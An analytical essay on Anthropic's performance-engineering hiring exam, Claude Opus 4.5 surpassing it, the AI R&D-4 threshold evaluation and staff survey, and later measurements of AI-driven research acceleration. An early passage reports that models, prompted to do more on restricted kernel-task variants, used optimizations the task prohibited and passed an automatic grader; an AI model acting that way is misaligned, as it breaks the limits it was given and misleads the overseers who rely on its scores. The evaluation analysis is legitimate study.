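Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the kernel task may be connected to the exam. Earlier system cards included two restricted variants of the task, called "multicore" and "vec", and two of the main steps in the four-hour version of the exam were spreading work across several cores and using vector instructions. However, many other kernels would benefit from the same techniques.

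The task almost certainly isn't the public version of the exam. A 252-fold speedup there would cut 147,734 cycles to about 585, but the best published score is 960. The four-hour version might have allowed a speedup that large because its chip had more cores.

If the kernel task is an earlier form of the exam, the 252× result and the hiring result measure much the same skill. If it's unrelated, the results provide more evidence, because Opus 4.5 did very well on two separate optimization problems.

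Anthropic's harness repeatedly prompts the model to consider whether it can do more, which should help with the early stopping in Hume's session. On the restricted variants, however, this prompting often led models to use optimizations the task prohibited. The automatic grader accepted these solutions, so the scores partly measured how readily models ignored instructions, and Anthropic dropped the variants. This matters for the comparison with employees, because an employee who broke the rules whenever a manager asked for a bit more would be a liability even if the code were fast.

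### The survey of heavy users

Because Opus 4.5 had passed most of the tests, Anthropic relied more on its staff. It asked 18 technical employees, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest Claude Code users, to spend over two hours testing the model on their own AI research and engineering work. They took notes, estimated how much more productive the model made them, and said whether it could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher.

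None of them thought Claude Opus 4.5 crossed the threshold. Two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%, or twice as much work done, and the mean was 220%.

The gap between these two figures comes from a few very high estimates. Nine of the 18 reported gains of at least 100%, and the other nine reported less. For the mean to be 220%, the top nine must have averaged gains of more than 340%, or over four times their normal output. Some people apparently found the model far more useful than others did, or were much more generous in their estimates.

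Under Anthropic's rule, the survey ruled out AI R&D-4 if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below three times normal. Opus 4.5 met both conditions comfortably, but it would have failed the second if the rule had used the mean, which works out to 3.2 times normal.

Because the respondents were chosen as heavy users, their productivity figures are a poor guide to what other employees would gain. But their unanimous answer about replacement is more convincing, since enthusiasts seem the most likely people to overrate the model, and these had seen it work on real problems. Mowshowitz thought a survey of such people could settle the question, and that if all 18 said the model couldn't yet serve as a replacement, it presumably couldn't.

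A bigger problem is that two hours, about the length of the hiring exam, is too short to find out whether a model would stay on track for several weeks. Participants had to extrapolate from their other experience with Claude, and they may not have noticed how much they were steering it.

They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. That doesn't mean they were dishonest, but small details in a survey can push answers in a convenient direction. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several such details in the survey for the next model, Opus 4.6:

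- **Framing:** The survey's introduction explained that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model crossed the threshold. A heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.
- **Answer options:** The lowest probability that participants could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought replacement was 40% likely and someone who thought it impossible gave the same answer.
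- **Follow-up:** Anthropic contacted five people whose first answers implied a higher risk, and asked them to clarify. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these conversations.

Anthropic hasn't published the questions from the Opus 4.5 survey, so the survey may not have had the same flaws. Two of METR's other criticisms clearly apply. The sample was small, and METR's controlled trials with programmers had made it skeptical that people can judge well how AI affects their productivity. The figures of 100% and 220% are therefore better evidence that employees liked the model than of how much faster they worked.

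The system card also reports that most participants would rather have lost access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that the harness contributed more to their productivity than the model did. It is easy to read too much into this finding, because someone who lost Opus 4.5 could presumably have used Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code instead, while someone who lost Claude Code would have lost the whole tool. The answers show that having a coding agent at all mattered more than the step from one model to the next.

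### What Anthropic thought the model lacked

Anthropic expected Opus 4.5 to struggle as a remote research engineer, even with the same information and access as a person. It thought the model would fail to investigate problems and work with colleagues the way a junior researcher could, and would probably lose coherence over several weeks of directing its own work. It also thought the model lacked broad judgment about situations. Survey participants similarly said that Opus 4.5 was excellent when they specified a task well, but that it didn't understand the wider goal as an employee would.

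Anthropic expected that models would soon solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can, and that their remaining limits would be in much longer work and in collaborating with people and organizations.

The hiring exam is about as short and well-defined as engineering work gets, and it involves no colleagues. Hume describes the work that remains for performance engineers as including difficult debugging and systems design, which are hard to test in two hours.

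### Is the distinction principled?

A sceptic could say that Anthropic changed its standard after the model passed the tests, deciding that what really mattered was something it had no test for.

The best defence against this charge is the wording of the threshold. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, over a year before Opus 4.5, and an early version referred to fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. A researcher's work lasts months and involves other people, so Anthropic didn't need to reinterpret the threshold to exclude a model that could do only short tasks.

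The test results also somewhat support the distinction. Opus 4.5 reached the threshold, at least in its best run, where Anthropic estimated that a person would need four to eight hours, but not where the estimate was 40 hours.

But the compiler task was well specified and involved no colleagues, so the model's failure there suggests that the size of a task is a difficulty in itself. "Short" and "well-defined" are different properties, though Anthropic tends to treat them as one. A long task with a clear score may be easier for a model than a short one with an unclear goal. On the hiring exam, Opus 4.5 kept improving its program for 11.5 hours because the simulator always showed whether a change had helped.

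Some short, well-defined tasks were also still too hard for Opus 4.5. It failed the unusual programming puzzle, with exact rules and an exact score, that Hume wrote for the replacement test. Unfamiliar problems were evidently another weakness, which Anthropic's distinction doesn't cover.

The case against Anthropic is stronger on evidence. In September, it had cited two reasons for judging Sonnet 4.5 to be below AI R&D-4: a score under the threshold on the second research suite, and a staff survey. By November, the first reason no longer applied. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Opus 4.5 was safe enough but called this "a concerning shift from benchmarks to vibes". Mowshowitz argued that a company that can no longer rely on a rule-out test needs a new one that doesn't depend on impressions, and that if a survey will decide the matter, the company should say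 so in advance.

That last criticism is only partly fair, since Anthropic had already listed the survey among its AI R&D-4 evaluations in September. Its policy also asks for an overall argument that a model is below the threshold, not just fixed tests. But Anthropic called the survey a new evaluation whose thresholds were likely to change, and it didn't say whether it had set them before seeing the answers.

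Anthropic's supporting argument that the model "just barely" reached the benchmark thresholds is also weak. That description fits the second research suite, but the speedup on the training code was four times its threshold, and the best kernel speedup was two and a half times its threshold.

Anthropic's judgment that the model is below the AI R&D-4 threshold is also in some tension with its policy. Under that policy, Anthropic is supposed to show that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold even with the improvements to prompts and harnesses that outsiders could plausibly make. Yet it acknowledged that models with a highly effective harness might not be very far from AI R&D-4. They could still be below it, but this leaves little margin for error in a judgment based largely on 18 people's opinions.

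On balance, the distinction between short and long tasks is principled, but Anthropic had little evidence about how Opus 4.5 would do on long ones. It could have tested this directly by giving the model a new researcher's first project, with the same access to colleagues and documents, and comparing their results after a month. This would have been expensive, and a month is a long time to delay a launch. Anthropic said only that it might build more tasks of this kind and might have to rely more on expert judgment.

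Anthropic also made the judgment about AI R&D-4 less important for later models by promising to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Even a perfect test of AI R&D-4 would miss part of the danger. METR points out that AI could greatly accelerate AI research without replacing researchers. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the direction. These models would still be unable to do a junior researcher's whole job, but progress could be fast enough to cause the problems Anthropic worries about. Anthropic comes closer to addressing this concern in its 2026 policy rewrite, which sets a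 threshold based on whether AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

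## What did the result do to Anthropic's hiring?

Anthropic could no longer use the exam to decide which applicants to hire. Opus 4.5 had reached the passing score in under an hour without help, and once Anthropic released the model, anyone could use it. An applicant's best strategy was to give the exam to Claude Code and wait. A good score would show only that the applicant had done this, or perhaps had paid for several attempts and submitted the best one.

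The exam was still somewhat useful after Opus 4 because the strongest applicants scored visibly better than the model. Opus 4.5 closed that gap, at least under a two-hour time limit.

Claude had already solved a live interview question that Hume wrote in 2023. Hume adapted it from an unusual problem at work because early Claude models could easily solve the common tasks Anthropic was asking about. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic was still using the question in January 2026 because its other live questions weren't AI-resistant either. Interviewers can at least watch what candidates do in a live interview, but nobody watches them take the take-home exam.

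### The options Hume rejected

Some colleagues suggested banning AI, which would have matched the company's usual rule for take-home tests. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) also applies that rule to live interviews.

Hume saw two problems with banning AI. Anthropic would have trouble enforcing the ban, and an unenforced ban would probably favor cheats, because honest applicants would be competing with people who quietly submitted Claude's work. Hume also thought that since people still did vital work at Anthropic with AI, a good engineer ought to be able to stand out in a test that allowed it. Hume didn't yet want to accept that people had an advantage only on tasks longer than a few hours.

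Other colleagues wanted to keep allowing AI and require applicants to do substantially better than Claude Code alone. Hume rejected this too, expecting people to fall too far behind Claude to steer it. The passing score would also have risen with each new model, making it hard to compare applicants from different months.

### Why not test the work that remains?

Hume says that Anthropic's performance engineers still have plenty to do. They track down difficult bugs, design systems, analyze performance, work out how to verify that systems are correct, and make Claude's code simpler and more elegant. Hume says these skills are hard to test objectively in applicants without a lot of time or shared context.

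A difficult bug in a large system makes a poor two-hour problem because an applicant might need days to learn how the system works. A design can't be scored with a number like a cycle count, and its flaws may not appear for months. Two good engineers can disagree about which version of a program is more elegant. Verification seems easier to test because an examiner could plant errors in a program and count how many the applicant finds, but the applicant could ask a model to look for them.

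A short, self-contained exam problem with an automatic score is easy to grade and fair to applicants, but it also lets a model try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that help.

### The first redesign

Hume worried that Opus 4.5 would solve any new exam too, or that the exam would be too hard for people to finish in two hours. But with Claude's help, trying one took little work. Hume took one of the trickiest kernel optimizations from work at Anthropic and reduced it to a simpler problem on a simulated machine, and Claude implemented the changes in less than a day.

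The problem was to transpose data (turn rows into columns) in a TPU's two-dimensional registers without causing bank conflicts. Fast storage on a chip is often split into banks that can each deliver one number per cycle. A bank conflict occurs when a program needs two numbers from the same bank in the same cycle, so one has to wait.

Suppose a chip has eight banks and stores an 8 × 8 grid row by row, with neighboring addresses in neighboring banks. The number in row *r* and column *c* has the address 8*r* + *c*, and its bank is the remainder after dividing that by eight, which is *c*. Reading a row takes one cycle because it uses all eight banks, but reading a column takes eight because the whole column is in one bank. A standard fix is to leave one address empty after each row. The address then becomes 9*r* + *c*, the bank becomes the remainder after dividing *r* + *c* by eight, and both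 rows and columns take one cycle. Hume's problem was presumably much harder than this.

Opus 4.5 found a shortcut that Hume hadn't thought of. It rewrote the entire program to transpose the computation and left the data as it was. In a simple case, a program that has to add up the rows of a grid, but receives the grid on its side, can add up the columns without moving any numbers.

The shortcut wouldn't have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then made progress but couldn't find the most efficient solution, and Hume seemed to have a new exam. He still had doubts and tried again with "ultrathink", a Claude Code feature that gives the model a larger thinking budget and that applicants could also have turned on. This time Claude solved the problem and even used the tricks for fixing bank conflicts.

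In hindsight, Hume thought this was the wrong problem to choose, because the training data contains so much about transposition and bank conflicts. Hume had worked out the original solution from first principles, while Claude could draw on other people's experience. This explanation is plausible, but Hume didn't test it. It accounts for Claude's knowledge of bank conflicts better than for the shortcut, because to transpose the computation, Claude had to identify something about this particular program.

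### The replacement test

Hume concluded that the next exam had to be strange enough for human reasoning to beat Claude's wider experience. He took inspiration from Zachtronics, which develops programming puzzle games. In one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, the player spreads a program across several communicating chips. Each chip holds about ten instructions and has only one or two registers, each of which stores a number.

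These limits force players to write programs in odd ways. For example, a program that alternates between two actions would normally store a 0 or a 1 to track which comes next. If no register is free, the player can write out both actions in sequence and loop back to the start, so that the chip's position in the program determines the next action. Hume mentions storing information in the instruction pointer like this as typical of good solutions.

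The replacement test is a set of puzzles that applicants try to solve in as few instructions as possible, using a tiny, heavily restricted instruction set. Hume first wrote one medium-hard puzzle and gave it to Opus 4.5, which failed. Hume then wrote more puzzles and had colleagues check that people less immersed in the problem could still outperform Claude. Hume doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 also got a longer thinking budget or several attempts in the harness, which would have been worth trying given what had happened with the first redesign.

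The old exam came with a detailed viewer, but the new one has no debugging tools. Its starting code only checks whether a solution is valid. Applicants can add print statements or have a coding model build an interactive debugger in a few minutes. Deciding how much effort to put into tools is part of the test. Leaving the tools out also gives applicants a sensible use for AI that doesn't solve the puzzles for them.

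Hume thinks the scores may depend less on luck than they did on the two-hour version, because the puzzles are largely independent. On the two-hour version, so much depended on getting past the memory limit that one missed idea could ruin a good applicant's score. If a hypothetical applicant had a 60% chance of doing well on any one puzzle, the standard deviation of their score would be 49 percentage points with one puzzle, but only about 15 with ten.

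Early evidence for the new exam was encouraging but limited. Hume reported that scores correlated well with the quality of applicants' past work, but he gave no figure. Anthropic can already learn about past work from a résumé. The old exam was most valuable for applicants with little experience on their résumés, and Anthropic could only learn whether the new exam works for them from their later performance in the job.

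Hume was sad to give up the realism and varied depth of the original. Hume thinks the old exam worked because it resembled real work, while the new one works because it simulates novel work. Testing engineers on novel work seems reasonable when Claude can do their routine tasks. But the puzzles might also favor people who have played many Zachtronics games, and Hume had originally tried not to reward specialist experience.

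### Has the replacement survived the models of 2026?

Neither Anthropic nor anyone else has published an answer. In January 2026, Hume called the test "Claude-resistant" and wondered how long it would last. At the end of October, TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) still reported only that Opus 4.5 hadn't solved the test's puzzles, although Anthropic had released several stronger models by then.

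There are good reasons to doubt that Hume's puzzle test has held up. Neither earlier version lasted much more than a year, and later models do far better on the old exam. But that exam poses a fairly familiar kind of problem, so their progress is weaker evidence about puzzles that Hume designed to be unfamiliar. Even if Anthropic still uses the test, that wouldn't prove much, since the company kept using a live question that Claude had solved. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing a current model's score without revealing the puzzles.

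### How Anthropic's hiring has changed since

In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on Claude.ai and the Claude Code desktop app, stopped giving coding interviews. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) writes that small coding challenges used to be a weak but useful predictor of success but no longer are. The change applies only to Rieseberg's team, although *A proposal* (2026), a Seldo.com blog post about hiring junior engineers, notes that people often misreport it as company policy.

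Hume thought the exam measured a useful skill until applicants could get Claude to do it for them. Rieseberg goes further and argues that the skill itself matters less, because the people who achieve most on the team do so regardless of how good they are at such tests. This is one manager's impression, and it has a statistical problem. If everyone on the team had to pass a coding interview to join, the remaining differences in coding skill might predict little, even if the interview had kept out people who would have struggled.

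Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement. According to TechSpot, the current approach is to look through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. These qualities are harder to score than a cycle count, and an applicant may also have had a lot of help with a prototype.

The company is also hiring a different mix of people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) find in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. Junior employees fell from 27% of technical hires to 9% after early 2025, according to the study as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Job postings for juniors have dropped especially sharply since December 2025, the month after Opus 4.5 came out. The percentages are shares of technical hires at a company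 that tripled in size in a year, so the number of junior hires fell by less than they suggest, if it fell at all.

Performance engineering was one of the most affected jobs. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of the study, reports that one interviewee said the team's needs had changed almost overnight. In an April 2026 internal survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

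The loss of the exam probably didn't cause the drop in junior openings. A simpler explanation is that Claude could now do much of the routine work Anthropic used to give juniors. But both changes hurt recent graduates, because the exam had given them a way in. Anthropic now has fewer junior openings and a less proven way to fill them. Rieseberg, who has seen fairly new engineers use AI to overtake experienced ones, is more hopeful. New engineers could do well despite the fewer openings if the few juniors who still get in are unusually good.

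### What other employers do

Many employers have chosen the option Hume rejected. TechSpot reports on an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, in which 62.5% of those in the information sector required formal skills tests in the initial application. Around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a survey by the interview software company CoderPad, in which 34% of hiring leaders didn't allow AI in interviews and assessments. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and both companies sell hiring products.

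Supervision solves Hume's enforcement problem and lets an employer keep its old questions, but it takes staff time, which Hume's exam was meant to save. Watching 1,000 applicants for two hours each would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. Supervision also doesn't answer Hume's objection that engineers use AI on the job.

Other employers allow AI but watch how candidates use it. The software company Datadog holds AI-assisted coding interviews for some roles, tells candidates in advance, and expects them to explain how and why they used AI. It also questions candidates live about their take-home work. Canva replaced its computer science interview with a mandatory AI-assisted one in 2025, and Meta replaced one of its two on-site coding rounds with an AI-assisted one, according to *A proposal*.

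*以后面试允许候选人用AI，面试官该怎么评估真实水平？* (赛博工位, 2026), an AI-generated article that draws on a Business Insider report, describes two ways of interviewing candidates who use AI. The startup Warp has dropped take-home tests and has candidates solve open-ended problems live with tools such as Claude Code. Its interviewers look for planning first and treat coding right away as a warning sign. The testing company Codility lets interviewers secretly instruct a candidate's AI tool to write faulty code, to see whether the candidate checks it. This comes close to testing the verification work on Hume's list, but the mistakes are planted rather than ones a strong model makes by itself.

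Jane Street, the trading firm where Hume used to work, has changed its interviews less. *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* describes new rounds that the firm began trying with campus candidates in the summer of 2026. In these rounds, candidates write less code and do more software design, code checking, and work with language models. Most rounds remain traditional coding interviews without AI, because the firm is looking for good instincts about software and doesn't think it needs a language model to find them.

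## What does the result show about automating AI engineering work?

Anthropic can no longer use the exam for hiring, but it still recruits performance engineers. It published the exam in January 2026 partly to find more of them, and its job posting offers a base salary of up to $850,000. How long Anthropic will keep hiring them depends partly on whether the exam result is an early sign of what will happen to the rest of the job, or whether Opus 4.5 did the part that was easiest to automate.

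### The case that the rest of the job will follow

In late 2023 Anthropic couldn't find enough performance engineers, and Hume assumed that no model could completely solve a problem that takes a good engineer several hours. Less than two years after the first candidates took the exam, a model outscored everyone who had taken the latest version. Models were also improving at related work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success rate on one benchmark for reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

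There is good reason to expect more of this. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favors the attempts that scored well. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of performance engineering. A kernel for a real TPU is harder to write than one for Hume's simulated chip, but a computer can time it just as easily. Many bugs come with a test that fails until someone fixes the bug. An agent could also build three versions of a system and measure which is fastest, which would take people far too long.

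The number of tasks that only people can do has also been shrinking. Claude eventually managed Hume's live interview question, the four-hour exam, the two-hour exam and the first attempt at a replacement, all of which had seemed to need something it lacked. The puzzles in the current test are the only known exception.

### The case that the exam was the easy part

Hume needed a problem that a stranger could understand within an hour and a computer could score, so the exam left out most of what makes engineering hard to automate, including colleagues, old code and unclear goals. Failed attempts on the exam also had no consequences, whereas a bad change on a real cluster can stop a training run that is using thousands of chips.

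The exam also has a fixed standard for correctness, since every program must produce exactly the same numbers as the original. For real kernels, the standard is often less clear. A kernel that uses less precise numbers can run faster, but rounding slightly changes its results. Whether that matters depends on the AI model, and any damage may show up only after weeks of training. An engineer has to decide with the researchers, without a simulator score to go by, whether the speed is worth the risk.

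Before optimizing anything, someone has to choose what to speed up. The best target might be a kernel, a network fault, or a part of the model that researchers could drop. The exam starts after that decision, but it does require one similar judgment, whether a program can still get much faster. Opus 4.5 got that wrong until Hume gave it a figure for how fast the program could run.

Both arguments could be right about November 2025, but they differ on whether progress on work that a computer can score will carry over to other work. MIT Technology Review treats this as the central question about METR's latest results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

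### Why one fast task doesn't make a fast job

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them, or 20%, on kernels. If a model makes the kernel work ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 hours. The other 32 hours stay the same, so the engineer finishes a week's work in 32.8 hours and can produce about 1.22 times as much. Even if kernels took no time, the engineer could produce only 1.25 times as much.

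In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and normally apply it to programs. It's why speeding up one Gemini kernel by 23% cut the model's training time by only 1%.

| Share of the job affected | Output if that share is 10 times faster | Output if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
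| 20% | 1.22× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |
| 100% | 10× | No limit |

Most of the gain from automating a job comes from automating the last tasks. If a model works ten times as fast as an engineer, automating the first half of the job doesn't quite double output, while going from 80% to 100% nearly triples it. A company could therefore hand most of an engineer's tasks to a model and see fairly modest gains for a while, then very large ones as the model takes over the rest.

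Checking the model's work reduces the gain. If the engineer in the example spends three hours a week reviewing the model's kernels, the same work takes 35.8 hours and output rises by only 12%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

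### When the calculation breaks down

The figure of 1.22 is right only if the other 32 hours stay the same. They may shrink, because people tend to work on speeding up slow steps. Anthropic reports that the number of code changes its staff and agents merged per day grew more than tenfold. Source control, the system that stores and combines those changes, then became the company's biggest development bottleneck. Within five months, Anthropic had moved to a version it built itself, so the bottleneck delayed the company for months but didn't set a lasting limit.

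Tenfold growth in merges doesn't mean ten times as much useful engineering. A merge can change a single line, and people may split their work into smaller merges when an agent writes the code.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer's mix of work stays the same. At $850,000 a year, an engineer costs about $16,000 a week in base salary, so spending two weeks on a kernel is only worthwhile if the faster kernel saves more than about $33,000. If an agent could do the job for $100, the cost of Opus 5's best exam score, it would be worth optimizing thousands of small kernels that nobody works on today. The company would then get far more kernel work done than the hours in the example suggest, and the faster kernels would make everyone's experiments cheaper.

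Finally, companies can change the job to suit the models. *On Jaggedness* notes that today's job definitions predate AI, and that employers may have strong incentives to make jobs less messy and easier to split up. The essay compares a job to a chain in which every step has to succeed. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, it completes the chain 60% of the time. Perfecting one step raises this only to 63%, but a company could redesign the process to avoid the steps the agent is worst at.

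For performance engineers, that might mean researchers specify in advance how much rounding error a kernel may introduce. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but then a computer can score the kernel, which makes the real job a bit more like the exam.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's first detailed figures on its own staff predate Opus 4.5. They come from an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, which the company published that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Respondents reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and getting about 50% more done. They also thought that 27% of their work with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. If the mix of work had stayed the same, the reported gains, taken literally, would mean that tasks done with Claude took a bit less than half as long as before. More than half of respondents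 said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

In February 2026 the system card for Opus 4.6 reported a best speedup of 427× on the kernel task, in an experimental harness. This was much higher than Opus 4.5's score, and Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to reach even 300×. Opus 4.5 had failed the only test with a 40-hour estimate, which was to write a compiler. A model could now do a task that would take an expert a week, at least if a computer could score it. But none of the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 thought it could soon replace a junior researcher, the same answer staff had given about Opus 4.5.

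By September, Anthropic was publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, which it describes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company gathered about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at its lowest level. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), one Claude model then investigated how people did these tasks, and another rated how automated they were.

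Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

Claude rates its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness of the index. But a constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise, so the trend is more believable than the level. The index also covers all of the company's research and development, and it measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

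For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR interviewed staff and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. On clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had historically (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

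This was more than many informed people expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card. By comparison, a job's output rises 1.9 times when just over half of it becomes ten times faster. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, since research also depends on computing power, but the comparison suggests that an acceleration of this size doesn't require models to do the whole job.

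It is harder to say how much METR's result shows. It had no control group, so it can't rule out that something else sped Anthropic up. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz highlights METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the most important missing evidence on whether the slow parts of the job will stay slow.

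### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published more about how often its agents fail. For *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated how many of the tasks its researchers delegated were successful without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates for longer tasks rose faster, which supports the view that models are gradually becoming able to do larger parts of the job. However, the mix of tasks changed during those months, as The Rundown AI points out, so the researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate.

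These figures seem slightly at odds with an earlier announcement. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because a system can complete some three-day tasks while failing most one-day tasks, but a human intern with that record would need a lot of supervision.

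The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Making inference faster and cheaper is a large part of what performance engineers do, so these tasks are probably among the closest to their job in the recent data. A 25% success rate on them, a year after a model beat every applicant on the exam, is some of the best evidence that the exam was easier for models than the job is. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rate covers only complex tasks, and inference code includes a lot besides kernels.

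OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents valuable anyway. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time per day in October, at OpenAI's list prices. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year, comparable to an engineer's salary. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much, but the answer is striking because respondents also complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

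### An experiment on making code faster

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the experiment closest to performance engineering, a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each person either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

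Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, because people who like AI can't choose the better model. The task is also more realistic than the exam because the code runs on actual hardware. But everyone had a capable model, so the result shows only how much a better model helps. Someone without AI might have needed far longer than eight hours, and Fable 5 might have done as well on its own as the people who used it.

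The gap between the two models looks larger on the exam than in the pilot. On the exam, Fable 5, working from a single prompt, beat four cooperating copies of Opus 4.6 by about 100 cycles. The gap may be smaller in the pilot because a person can compensate for a weaker model, as the best human candidate did with Claude 4. It may also be smaller because real code contains more of the obstacles that the exam leaves out. Repeating the pilot with two more groups, one without AI and one in which the model worked alone, would help separate these explanations.

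### Do longer tasks follow?

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original tasks, it doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which Anthropic describes as near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

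The trend looks fairly solid, but the exact horizons look less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's estimates of human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

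Progress looks much slower on the work that people actually delegate to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with a projection of METR's trend, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The projection gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply task lengths of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

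Two of the objections Naam discusses seem serious. One is that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of the ones in the comparison, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. The other is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because an idea doesn't work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%. METR's tasks have less of this problem, since human testers completed many of them.

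Even so, impossible tasks can't easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI similarly found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify answers. It warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

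### Can models choose what to work on?

If models were good only at carrying out instructions, people would still have to do the slowest part of the work, which is choosing the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models make this choice, separately from how well they code. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. The budget is 40 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever runs out first. *TasteVal* compares the model with the best expert attempt on each task, using 24 recruited experts, at least two per task.

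The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to get equally good results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Measured by computation, models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

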